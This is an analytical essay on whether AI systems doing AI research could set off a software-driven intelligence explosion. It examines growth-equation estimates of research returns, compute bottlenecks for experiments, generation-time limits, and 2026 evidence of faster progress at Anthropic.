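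Whether AI research done by AI could speed itself up matters most if the first AGI is expensive to run. If the AI's own research made software improve faster and faster, its developer could be running 100 times as many copies on the same chips in much less than the four years this would take at the recent pace of progress. This would be a software-driven intelligence explosion, a dramatic acceleration that needs no new hardware, so expensive hardware would slow takeoff much less. The calculations below assume that AI researchers have enough compute for their experiments. If they don't, their research would speed itself up less.

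### The condition for acceleration

Most attempts to answer the question use an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how technology grows. Let A be the quality of AI software and E the research effort, meaning the number of researchers adjusted for their ability and speed. Then, with ^ meaning "to the power of",

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left side is the rate at which software improves. λ (lambda) measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling them makes progress only about 1.4 times as fast, because researchers duplicate one another's work and some steps have to wait for others. β (beta) is how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 1 and the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of software quality takes twice as long as the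 one before.

Once AI does all the research, better software also increases the research effort. Chan and colleagues reason that if AI becomes twice as efficient to run, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Research effort is then proportional to software quality, or E = kA, where k depends on how many chips there are and how much compute each researcher needs. Putting this into the equation gives

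dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β), where c = k^λ

and dividing by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate = c × A^(λ−β)

As software improves, the growth rate rises if λ is larger than β and falls if λ is smaller. Researchers usually express this as a ratio, r = λ/β, called the returns to research effort, so progress accelerates when r is above 1.

r is also the number of times software quality doubles, in the long run, for each doubling of research effort. If r is 2, researchers need to become only 1.4 times as numerous to double software quality again at the same pace. But doubling the quality doubles the number of AI researchers, which is more than enough, so progress speeds up. If r is 0.5, keeping the pace would take four times as many researchers, and progress slows down.

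The cost of running AI affects k but not r. High running costs can therefore delay the loop for years, but they don't determine whether it accelerates once AI has taken over the research.

The assumption that E rises in proportion to A is safest for improvements that make AI cheaper to run. Other improvements let a developer train a more capable model on the same chips, which gives the developer better researchers rather than more. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers still rises in proportion, but call this potentially questionable. Ord points out that the efficiency version describes a "labour explosion" more than an intelligence explosion. He considers it something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent whenever that was more useful.

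### Estimates from past research

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They measured research effort by the number of papers published in each field, and results by existing estimates of how fast the field's software had improved. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, and the highest is for language models.

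All three central estimates are above the threshold, but the uncertainty is large. The 90% interval for language models runs from 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two fields run from 0.73 to 2.09 and from 0.38 to 2.71, so they include values at which progress would slow down. There is also little data for estimating λ and β, only a single average rate of improvement for each field.

Papers are also a poor measure of the work that goes into a language model. For example, the design of modern language models owes a lot to an idea from computer vision, and papers on language don't count the effort behind it. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second method, based on OpenAI's own growth between 2022 and 2025. If software improves at a steady rate,

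r = log(yearly improvement in software) / log(yearly growth in research effort)

OpenAI's compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. Ho and Whitfill give compute about two thirds of the weight because it accounts for about that share of research spending. With that weighting, total research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. They assume software improved about threefold a year, which makes r about 0.95, just below the threshold.

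Cunningham and colleagues list other estimates of software progress that would put r above 1. One is 3.5-fold a year, which would make r about 1.1 in this calculation. A 2026 estimate by Ho, covering every stage of making a model, is 10-fold a year, which would make r about 2. So whether the loop accelerates may depend on whether software has been improving slightly less or slightly more than 3.2-fold a year, and nobody can yet measure it that precisely.

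OpenAI also benefits from research that other people publish. Ho and Whitfill think that academic research has grown more slowly than the companies' own, so including it would lower the estimated growth of research effort and raise r. But Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* says that the simple model overstates the case for acceleration if software progress elsewhere has contributed to the gains.

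### From r to a forecast

Chan and colleagues used Ho and Whitfill's paper-based estimates to work out how quickly progress could accelerate. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so r is about 1.39. The growth rate of software quality, A, is proportional to A^0.39, so it rises by a factor of 2^0.39, or about 1.31, each time A doubles. Each doubling therefore takes about 76% as long as the one before.

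For the first doubling they use 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements take to double the efficiency of training. The growth rate is ten times higher after about 8.5 doublings, which they round up to nine. The total time is

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The table compares this with two other cases. It uses λ = 0.8 and β = 1 for r = 0.8.

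| Doubling of software quality | r = 1.39 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Third | 2.6 | 4.5 | 5.9 |
| Fifth | 1.5 | 4.5 | 7.8 |
| Seventh | 0.9 | 4.5 | 10.3 |
| Ninth | 0.5 | 4.5 | 13.6 |
| All nine | 17 | 40.5 | 75 |

Nine doublings make software about 500 times better. They take less than a year and a half if r is 1.39, and more than six years if r is 0.8. A fixed number of human researchers would need almost 200 years if β is 1.

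The 17-month estimate also depends on the starting pace. If software efficiency initially doubles every 8.4 months, as the estimate for 2012 to 2023 suggests, progress takes 32 months to reach the tenfold pace. But Chan and colleagues start from today's pace, which assumes that AI researchers initially achieve only as much as today's human researchers. If millions of AI researchers started work at once, the pace could jump on the first day.

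Because of that jump, a low r doesn't guarantee a slow takeoff. Suppose r is 0.8 and automation increases research effort tenfold overnight. The pace of software progress rises about sixfold, then declines as ideas become harder to find. It falls back to today's level after about two years, by which time software is 10,000 times better. At today's pace, that improvement would take five years. Davidson's best guess is that going from AI that can do a fifth of cognitive tasks to AGI takes the same 10,000-fold increase in effective compute.

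A weakness in Chan and colleagues' calculation is its λ of 1.40, which implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, even though researchers usually get in each other's way. Ho and Whitfill call values above 1 unrealistic. They say the data are too poor to estimate λ and β separately, but hope that their ratio is still about right.

But speed depends on the difference between λ and β, so the ratio isn't enough to predict it. Halving both leaves r at 1.39 but cuts the difference from 0.39 to about 0.2. Each doubling then takes 87% as long as the one before, and the tenfold pace comes after 32 months instead of 17. So even if the estimate of r is correct, the forecast of 17 months could be far too short.

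### Why past data may overstate r

The largest problem is that developers used more and more compute while they improved their software. Chan and colleagues warn that some of the progress attributed to better software may have come from the added compute, or have been possible only because of it. Their example is the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, which gives large gains when trained with a lot of compute but much smaller ones with little.

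Davidson gives a related reason why r would be lower than in the past if the amount of hardware stayed fixed. Each time hardware grew, researchers could look for algorithms that worked only at the new scale, where the easy discoveries had not yet been made. With fixed hardware, AI researchers would be looking for algorithms at a scale that others had already explored.

This could reverse the result. If half of the past doublings in software quality depended on growing compute, r would fall from 1.39 to about 0.7. Nobody knows the true share. In another study, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms for the initial training of language models improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but 1.5-fold at small scale. The gap suggests that the effect of growing compute is large.

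The true value of r could also be higher than the estimates. Most of the estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, such as better ways of using tools. And if one genius is worth more than any number of mediocre researchers, making AI more capable increases research effort by more than the equation assumes.

The equation itself may fail when research effort grows very quickly. Economists have tested it on industries and countries where research effort grows by a few percent a year, but in an intelligence explosion that effort might grow a thousandfold in a year or two. The equation has no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, so it implies that enough of them could finish a century of research in five minutes. Ho and Whitfill consider this implausible because researchers would still have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries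 depend on earlier ones. They propose testing the assumptions directly, for example by giving randomly chosen researchers different amounts of compute and comparing what they discover.

### The time for one trip round the loop

If every doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings take only 4.5 / (1 − 0.76) months, or about 19 months. Under this equation, AI software would become infinitely good about two months after reaching the tenfold pace. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this would really happen, and asks what would have to be true for it to happen even in theory.

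AI improves in steps, although the equation treats improvement as continuous. A developer finishes a model, the model helps with research, and the results go into the next model. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. If the generation time can never fall below some minimum, only a finite number of cycles fit into any finite period. Each cycle adds a finite amount, so AI can't improve without limit in that period, however large the gains per cycle become.

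Ord proves that this kind of explosion requires the total gain from all the trips to be infinite and their total time to be finite. If the first trip takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many trips take two years. If the trips take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, the total time is infinite, and the explosion never reaches infinity. Larger gains can't make up for times that shrink too slowly, but if the times shrink fast enough, even small and declining gains are enough, as long as their total is infinite.

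Suppose each round of research takes three months, the AI doing the research stays the same during the round, and the first round improves software by 59%, which is today's pace. With Chan and colleagues' parameters, software is then about 10 times better after a year, 80 times after 18 months and 2,300 times after two years. In the continuous version, it is about 500 times better after 17 months and infinitely good after 19. The fixed delay removes the infinity but postpones a 500-fold improvement by only about half a year.

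The time each round of improvement takes depends greatly on what is being improved. Ord says AI can redesign a scaffold (the program that gives a model its tools and instructions) in seconds, while improving a model's initial training takes months and replacing the machines that print chips takes decades. The fastest improvements affect only a small part of what makes AI good at research, so he expects their benefits to run out quickly unless the rest improves too.

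Forethought argues that better algorithms could keep shortening training runs and experiments, since they have made both more efficient in the past. But a developer that can train a model with half the compute can either finish in half the time or use the full time to train a better model, and competition has often favoured the second option.

Ord finds it plausible that an intelligence explosion would pass through several phases. As AI took over the research, generation times would fall and growth would become faster than exponential. Once generation times couldn't fall further, growth would settle at a steady but very high rate. It would then slow down as AI approached limits set by the hardware, the training data or the kind of algorithm.

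This makes it hard to recognise an explosion from early measurements. If an AI's quality grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third, it would be improving faster than exponentially, but continuing that pattern would not make it infinitely good in finite time. Ord recommends that AI companies report their generation times, which would show how much room there is for further acceleration. He doesn't regard slower explosions as safe. If AI made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, the world would still get a decade of progress every year.

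### Loops that accelerate and then stall

Progress could also accelerate for a while and then stop accelerating because AI improves only some of the things progress depends on. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt". In their example, making a model requires two processes, each using half of the total compute. If AI makes one of them a million times more efficient, the whole becomes only about twice as efficient, and further progress depends on the other process. Some kinds of software also have little room for improvement. If the code that runs calculations on a chip already uses 50% of the chip's capacity, it can become at most twice as efficient.

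Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with tasks where computers can easily check the results, such as making a model run faster. New model designs are harder to test, so AI may help less with them.

The same difference could keep an explosion narrow. AI might become far better than people at optimising algorithms while improving much more slowly at work that requires scarce data or slow real-world tests. Ord similarly suggests that even with unlimited effective compute, today's methods might not produce an AI that is good at tasks with no clear way to score the answers. In either case, the software loop could accelerate by every measure an AI company uses while the rest of the economy changed much less.

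A software loop that is too weak to accelerate alone could still be part of a larger loop that does. Cunningham and colleagues show that if better AI earns its developer more money, and the developer spends it on chips and data, the effects add to those of better software. The larger loop is slower, because earning money and building data centres take time, and the cost of hardware matters more in it than in the software loop alone.

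### How strong the loop is now

Estimates of r describe a future in which AI does all AI research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI already speeds up research enough for progress to keep accelerating with no growth in staff or compute. They measure AI's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. They calculate that progress accelerates by itself if a one-point rise in the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that a one-point rise has made it 9% more productive since developers introduced coding agents (AI that writes and runs code by itself).

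If each point raises productivity by 9%, ten points multiply it by about 2.4. If each point raises it by 15%, ten points multiply it by about 4. AI can therefore make research much faster even if the acceleration doesn't sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues think the true gain per point has been increasing and don't rule out that it will soon reach the threshold.

The 9% is uncertain because it relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers. The evidence also comes from a small group of people. Whitfill co-wrote both this paper and the estimates of r that Chan and colleagues used, so their agreement is less reassuring than agreement between separate teams.

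AI companies report that AI does a quickly growing share of their research. In September 2026 Anthropic said that its AI model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Chan and colleagues describe this as work that AI completes by itself with only high-level human supervision, and say that the share was 1% in March. AI also wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic approved in May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025.

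These shares don't directly show how much faster research has become. If Claude had fully automated 26% of the tasks, Davidson's formula for research bottlenecks would imply that research was 1.4 to 2.5 times as fast. But leading work under supervision isn't the same as fully automating it, and the tasks that people still do may matter most. Anthropic also measured these shares itself.

The best outside evidence is a study that METR published on 5 November 2026. METR's researchers worked with Anthropic from August to October, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. They interviewed staff and saw data on training, compute and the performance of unreleased models. They used Anthropic's own index of benchmark results to estimate that AI ability was improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5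 to 2.8. They widened the range to 1.3 to 3 to allow for other uncertainties.

METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, and concluded that growth in compute didn't explain the acceleration. This is much stronger evidence for the loop than the share of code that AI writes, because it concerns how fast the models are improving. METR also found that Anthropic's researchers mainly use AI as an assistant and that AI's fully independent contributions aren't yet driving progress, though they may soon matter more.

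In informal polls, some Anthropic employees said the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, far more than the 1.9-fold acceleration METR measured. Much of a researcher's work could speed up without new models arriving that much faster, because the slowest steps hold back the rest. People may also overestimate how much AI helps them. If so, Cunningham and colleagues' 9% is probably too high, since it also relies on reports of how much AI helps.

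METR's estimate has several weaknesses. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much AI has improved in general. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the period METR used for comparison. And Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement more than usual.

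Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much, and promised the company would publish its own analysis.

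One year of faster AI progress doesn't show that progress will keep accelerating. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found an earlier acceleration that seemed to coincide with the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. A new method can raise the pace once without causing AI research to keep speeding itself up. To show that this feedback sustains itself, researchers would have to find that the pace is still rising after accounting for growth in compute and staff.

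Full automation still appears some way off. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models, including the two that lead its capabilities index, on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

Better estimates will probably have to come from the AI companies. To measure how fast research effort is growing, researchers need to know how much the companies spend on staff, experiments and running AI that does research. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the last, which would grow fastest if AI took over the work.

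## Whether a shortage of compute for experiments would stop the speed-up

If an AI company had 1,000 researchers and enough chips to run 500 substantial experiments a week, each researcher could test an idea about once every two weeks. The company might then build an AI that can do their job and run a million copies of it, but be unable to get any more chips for experiments. Its research workforce would grow a thousandfold, and each researcher could test an idea only about once every 38 years.

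Between turns, the AI researchers could still study every earlier result, debate which ideas to test, and catch bugs that would waste a week of computing. But machine learning researchers rarely know whether an idea is good until they try it, and ideas get harder to find, so each new one takes more runs than the last. Progress would speed up until the company was choosing its 500 weekly experiments as well as anyone could, and would then slow down again. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson considers this one of the strongest objections to a software-driven intelligence explosion, but it doesn't convince him.

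The shortage is worse if the AI takes a lot of compute to run, because every copy uses chips that could have run experiments. The calculations below leave this out and hold experiment compute fixed.

### What a thousandfold gain is worth

The answer depends on how well thinking can replace testing. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarce one holds back the total. Let L be research labour and C experiment compute, both as multiples of today's amounts. If the two have equal weight,

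research effort = (½ × C^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

In the example, C stays at 1 and L rises to 1,000. If σ is 2, ρ is 0.5, and research effort becomes (½ + ½ × √1,000)², or about 266 times today's. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1, and research effort becomes 1 / (½ + ½ × 1/1,000), or just under 2 times today's. If progress is proportional to research effort, the same million researchers make it hundreds of times faster in the first case and about twice as fast in the second.

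| σ | Effort with 1,000 times the researchers | With 1,000,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 266 | 250,000 | None |
| 1 | 32 | 1,000 | None |
| 0.91 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

If the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute is below 1, there is a limit to how much more or better researchers can speed up AI research without more compute. Epoch AI, in an argument that Forethought quotes, cited an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. If AI research had the same elasticity, its pace could never rise more than about sixfold without more chips.

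The ceiling also depends on the weights, which Forethought sets at a half each for simplicity. With the two-thirds weight that Ho and Whitfill gave compute, the ceiling for a σ of 0.83 falls from 32 to less than 8.

The value of σ also determines how much the running cost of the first AGI matters to AI research. If σ is 0.5, having ten times as many researchers multiplies research effort by 1.8, and having a thousand times as many multiplies it by only 2. A company that could afford a few thousand copies would then progress almost as fast as one with millions. Cheap copies speed up research much only if σ is close to or above 1.

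### What four companies' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out when progress would keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips, then tried to estimate σ. If σ is above 1, r, the returns to research effort, must be above 1. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's weight must be above 1. With equal weights, r would have to be above 2, but Ho and Whitfill's central estimates from past papers run only from 1.2 to 1.9. If σ is below 1, progress keeps accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu think this implausible, because human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI. A σ below 1 still allows a large burst of progress before progress reaches its ceiling.

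Whitfill and Wu's data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The tables give 27 firm-years, although the periods listed for the four companies add up to 25. For each company and year, they collected or estimated the number of staff, the average wage, the price of computing and the compute used for research. They assumed that AI did none of the research before 2025.

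The method relies on how companies responded as computing became cheaper relative to staff. If σ is 2.6, a tenfold fall in the relative price of computing leads a company to use about 400 times as much of it per researcher, so its computing bill grows much faster than its wage bill. If σ is 0.5, the company uses only about three times as much, and its computing bill shrinks relative to wages.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, at 2.58 when they treated raw compute as the input. This makes the two strong substitutes. In a second model, they replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, meaning experiments close in size to its main training runs. They calculated this number by dividing research compute by training compute and multiplying by a constant that allows for learning from smaller runs.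 The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers are useless unless the company can also run more near-frontier experiments.

The two models disagree because computing became cheaper while near-frontier experiments became more expensive. Suppose the price of computing falls tenfold while training runs grow a thousandfold. An experiment that uses 1% as much computing as a training run then costs a hundred times more. Companies devoted a growing share of their research budgets to computing throughout the period. The first model uses the falling price of computing, so the growing share suggests that computing could replace researchers. The second uses the rising cost of near-frontier experiments, so the same trend suggests that companies couldn't do without the computing those experiments required.

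Whitfill and Wu don't know which model is right. The first uses better data, but accounting for the size of training runs changed its estimate from 2.58 to −0.10, and it shouldn't have changed if that model were correct.

The study's weakest data are on research compute. Whitfill and Wu's only source was a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied this ratio to every company in every year. The estimates of σ would be unaffected if the true ratio was different but constant, but both could be wrong if it changed. Whitfill and Wu warn that the second estimate could be "badly wrong", because a fixed ratio amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and that number is the input whose effect the second model is supposed to measure. Even the 2024 figure is doubtful, since OpenAI seems to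 have used most of its research and development compute that year for experiments and other research, not for final training runs.

The second model also uses training compute twice, first to calculate research compute and then as one of the variables used to explain it. The model fits the data almost perfectly, but a good fit is to be expected when the same number is on both sides of the equation.

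Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis in several ways and describe the results as qualitatively similar. The second model always gave a σ near or below zero. The first gave 1.5 for the years from 2020 and 2.3 for DeepMind alone, but 0.89, only about one standard error below 1, when they calculated the price of computing differently. The evidence that raw compute and researchers are substitutes therefore depends partly on how one calculates that price.

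### Gains that appear only at large scale

Chan and colleagues say the evidence on compute is mixed. They accept that a software-driven intelligence explosion looks impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but say it is unclear whether experiments have to grow that much.

The history of language models gives some reason to think so. One estimate is that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out where this improvement came from. They trained very small models with and without the best-known inventions of the period and measured how much compute each invention saved. Together, the inventions they tested made training less than 10 times more efficient. Adding published estimates for better data and other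 changes that they couldn't test brought the total to about 76 times, which is still almost 300 times smaller than the 22,000-fold estimate.

They then compared the LSTM, a leading design for language models until about 2017, with its replacement, the Transformer, at a range of sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extrapolating to the compute that developers used in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that switching to an early version of the Transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of about 350. This switch and a better way of dividing compute between model size and training data, whose benefit also depends on scale, together account for 88% of the gains they could explain, measured in orders of magnitude.

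If they are right, past data overstate how fast software improves when compute is fixed. A developer that invented nothing after the Transformer but trained a bigger one each year would have seemed to make rapid algorithmic progress when compared with an LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues calculate an apparent rate of 63% a year in one such case, although the developer makes no progress over the previous year's design. A company with a fixed stock of chips would get no more of this growth. It would still have the scale it had already reached, so a new design as important as the Transformer could bring a large gain at once.

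Good ideas are also harder to find when their benefits depend on scale. An invention that would greatly improve a large model may seem to help a small one only modestly, or even harm it, so a company might have to use a lot of compute before it noticed the invention's value. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson summarises research by his team at the University of Chicago, which similarly found that the improvements that help most at scale take the most compute to find and validate.

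Gundlach and colleagues used models with at most 29 million parameters and got their 350-fold figure by extrapolating over several orders of magnitude of compute, so a small error in the slope would change it a great deal. The LSTMs might also have done better if researchers had tuned them as much as they have since tuned Transformers. The study doesn't test the effect of training data, and it stops at 2023, before reinforcement learning became a large part of training.

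Its method also weakens the objection to small experiments. Gundlach and colleagues trained tiny models of several sizes and extended the trend to find that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. If this extrapolation is reliable enough to support their conclusion, AI researchers could use it to find another advance like the Transformer without large runs; otherwise, the 350-fold figure is doubtful.

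### Getting more from each experiment

Extrapolation from small experiments is also Forethought's most important reply. If a company can learn what it needs from runs a thousandth the size of its largest, it can do a thousand of them with the compute that its largest run uses. AI researchers might also find better ways to extrapolate, so that ever smaller runs would be enough. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, a fixed ability to extrapolate changes neither the estimate of σ nor the conditions for an explosion, because it multiplies the number of experiments by the same factor every year. Extrapolation would relax the limit only if it kept improving.

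Small experiments have misled good researchers before. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI used fairly small models to work out how developers should divide a growing compute budget between larger models and more data. They recommended putting too much of it into larger models. A team at DeepMind corrected the error two years later, after larger experiments. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at the scale of 2023 training runs, the mistake would have wasted almost three quarters of a run's compute. Later researchers traced it to details that mattered more in small models. More careful researchers might have caught these details, and AI researchers might catch similar ones if they are numerous and patient. But nobody can be sure in advance which details will matter at the next scale.

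Better researchers could also waste fewer experiments by designing more informative tests, stopping failing runs early and choosing more promising ideas. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at their company were as good as its best employee. The median answer was six times. These were informal guesses, and they concern ability, which the usual estimates of σ leave out because they count workers without measuring their skill. Good judgement can also save only so much. If one experiment in ten now teaches researchers something useful, perfect judgement would give them at most ten times as many useful results from the same chips. They would then be waiting for chips again, while ideas kept getting harder to find.

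Progress in software could also raise the limit, because more efficient algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If training becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. But the company will use the same improvement to train a better model, so an experiment that is 1% of the size of its main training run will take as many chips as before. Efficiency gains therefore help only if experiments on models with the ability of earlier ones are still informative.

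Forethought replies that near-frontier experiments have been getting scarcer for a decade, but algorithmic progress has shown no sign of slowing. Training runs have recently grown about fivefold a year and the supply of new computing power about 2.5-fold, so the number of near-frontier experiments that the world's chips could run has been falling quickly. If σ were close to zero, algorithmic progress should have slowed, so its steady pace is good evidence against the most extreme form of the objection. But if much of the measured progress came from growing compute, as Gundlach and colleagues argue, this evidence is weaker, because real invention might have slowed without anyone noticing.

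Forethought also distrusts estimates of σ from manufacturing because they usually describe what happens within about a year, when the ratio of workers to machines changes by a factor of about two. An intelligence explosion would multiply that ratio by thousands. Over longer periods, σ tends to be closer to 1, perhaps because firms find new ways of working that suit whatever they have most of. AI researchers who think quickly might reorganise their work in days or weeks, for instance by moving to improvements that need little compute, such as better tools for an existing model. These are fair reasons to doubt that 0.7 applies to AI research, though they don't provide a better estimate. If the new way of working also needs testing, it will have to wait for chips too.

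Labour can replace compute in principle, because enough AI researchers could do an experiment's arithmetic in their heads. But AI researchers also run on chips, and working through a training run this way would take far more chips than running it directly.

Davidson puts σ between about 0.83 and 1. He bases this on conversations with AI researchers about what abundant labour could do, which convinced him that a maximum speed-up below 10-fold is implausible and one below 30-fold is somewhat implausible. He concludes that a shortage of compute would make little difference until the research workforce had grown about 100,000-fold. The table suggests that it would matter sooner. With a thousand times as many researchers, progress is 32 times as fast if σ is 1 but only 10 times as fast if σ is 0.83. If compute has two thirds of the weight, the speed-up with σ at 0.83 falls to about 4-fold.

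Davidson gives a 10% to 40% chance that AI software will improve enough in under a year to raise effective training compute by five orders of magnitude without new hardware. At the average pace from 2012 to 2023, that much software progress would take more than a decade.

### More chips, and more work at once

The objection applies to a fixed stock of chips, but companies keep buying more. If a company kept its training runs the same size while its stock of chips grew 2.5-fold a year, it could run ten times as many near-frontier experiments after two and a half years. Progress could then accelerate even if extra researchers didn't help, though only as fast as the hardware supply allowed. So far, companies have preferred to use additional chips for bigger training runs.

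*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models the case in which AI improves both hardware and software. Progress in one field helps research in the others. Better chips, for example, allow more experiments on software. Growing output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two effects together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas, even if neither would alone. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and just 5% of the work in other fields leads to a singularity within six years. "Singularity" here means infinite growth, so the figure shouldn't be read literally.

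This is the study Chan and colleagues cite on tasks that are hard to automate. Its result suggests that a shortage of compute would delay the speed-up rather than permanently prevent it. Six years is still much longer than the 17 months Chan and colleagues calculated for a tenfold faster pace, and the extra time would help anyone trying to respond.

Another limit is how much research people or AIs can usefully do at the same time, and buying chips wouldn't help with that. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that two identical factories make twice as many goods as one, whereas two research teams that discover the same thing are hardly better than one. Like Ho and Whitfill, Trammell rejects the usual growth equations' implication that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast.

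If an experiment takes ten days and researchers need its result to design the next one, they can complete 36 rounds a year. A thousand times as many chips would let them run a thousand times as many experiments in each round, but not more rounds. Some experiments in each round will also overlap, especially if the researchers are copies of one model with the same blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

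Better tools can raise the limit. AI researchers could share code and results instantly and start work without years of education, so Trammell expects that replacing people with AI might allow much more research to go on at once. After that, the outcome depends on how fast the tools for dividing and combining work improve:

- If they improve at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the usual predictions hold.
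- If they improve more slowly than the workforce but faster than technology in general, there is still an explosion, but it takes longer.
- If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may make progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

An r above 1 is therefore necessary but not sufficient for an explosion in Trammell's model. He still thinks automating research will probably cause an explosion. His argument is theoretical, and he says hardly anyone has studied how fast such tools improve.

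### What would settle the question

Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for the same length of time, such as speeding up NanoGPT, a small open-source program for training language models. Researchers could measure how many agents it takes before extra ones mostly repeat each other's work, and whether better coordination tools raise that number. Keeping the problem and the time fixed helps separate the effect of this crowding from the effect of ideas getting harder to find over longer periods.

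The same set-up could measure σ if researchers also varied the compute for experiments. They could randomly assign some groups ten times as many agents, others ten times as much compute, and others both. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to measure σ directly. The groups would have to be large. With equal weights, ten times as many agents should make progress 2.8 times as fast if σ is 0.83 and 3.2 times as fast if it is 1. A small trial could easily miss that difference, even though only the lower value implies a ceiling. With a thousand times as many agents, the figures are 10 and 32, which are much easier to tell apart. Cunningham and colleagues also list an open problem about the returns to research when its inputs stop growing in balance, as they would if AI multiplied the researchers but not the chips.

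A trial on NanoGPT couldn't show whether results from small models hold at the frontier, and Whitfill and Wu's two models differ on this point. AI companies probably have the evidence already, because they regularly test ideas on small models and then try the best ones in large training runs. If they disclosed how often results from the small tests held in the large runs, and how large a test had to be as their models grew, outsiders could tell whether experiments have to grow along with training runs. Reliable results from tests of a constant size would be strong evidence against the bottleneck. If the tests had needed to grow along with training runs, a software loop on fixed hardware would probably stall.

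Better estimates of r need a breakdown of companies' research spending, and Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report one. Yearly figures would let Whitfill and Wu replace their fixed ratio of one third with real data. Once AI does most of the research, the split between compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers would be especially informative, because a company that kept moving chips from experiments to AI researchers would show that it expected more from extra thinking than from extra tests.

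## Whether ability jumps at a threshold or rises by small steps

Most of the calculations so far assume that AI software improves smoothly. But AI ability could also jump far above its earlier trend (a discontinuity). The amount of hardware already in place would then matter much more.

At the end of 2025 the world had AI chips equivalent to about 16 million H100s. Suppose the existing software needs 1,000 of these chips to do one person's job, and a better algorithm needs only one. The world's chips can then run 16,000 AI workers with the old software and 16 million with the new. If somebody finds the algorithm in one step, a large hardware overhang appears suddenly, and chip owners can switch to the new software within days. If software instead improves threefold a year, roughly its recent pace, the same gain takes a little over six years. The chips can run 48,000 workers after one year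 and about 430,000 after three, so people have some time to put each year's workers to use, and to notice problems with them, before the next year's arrive.

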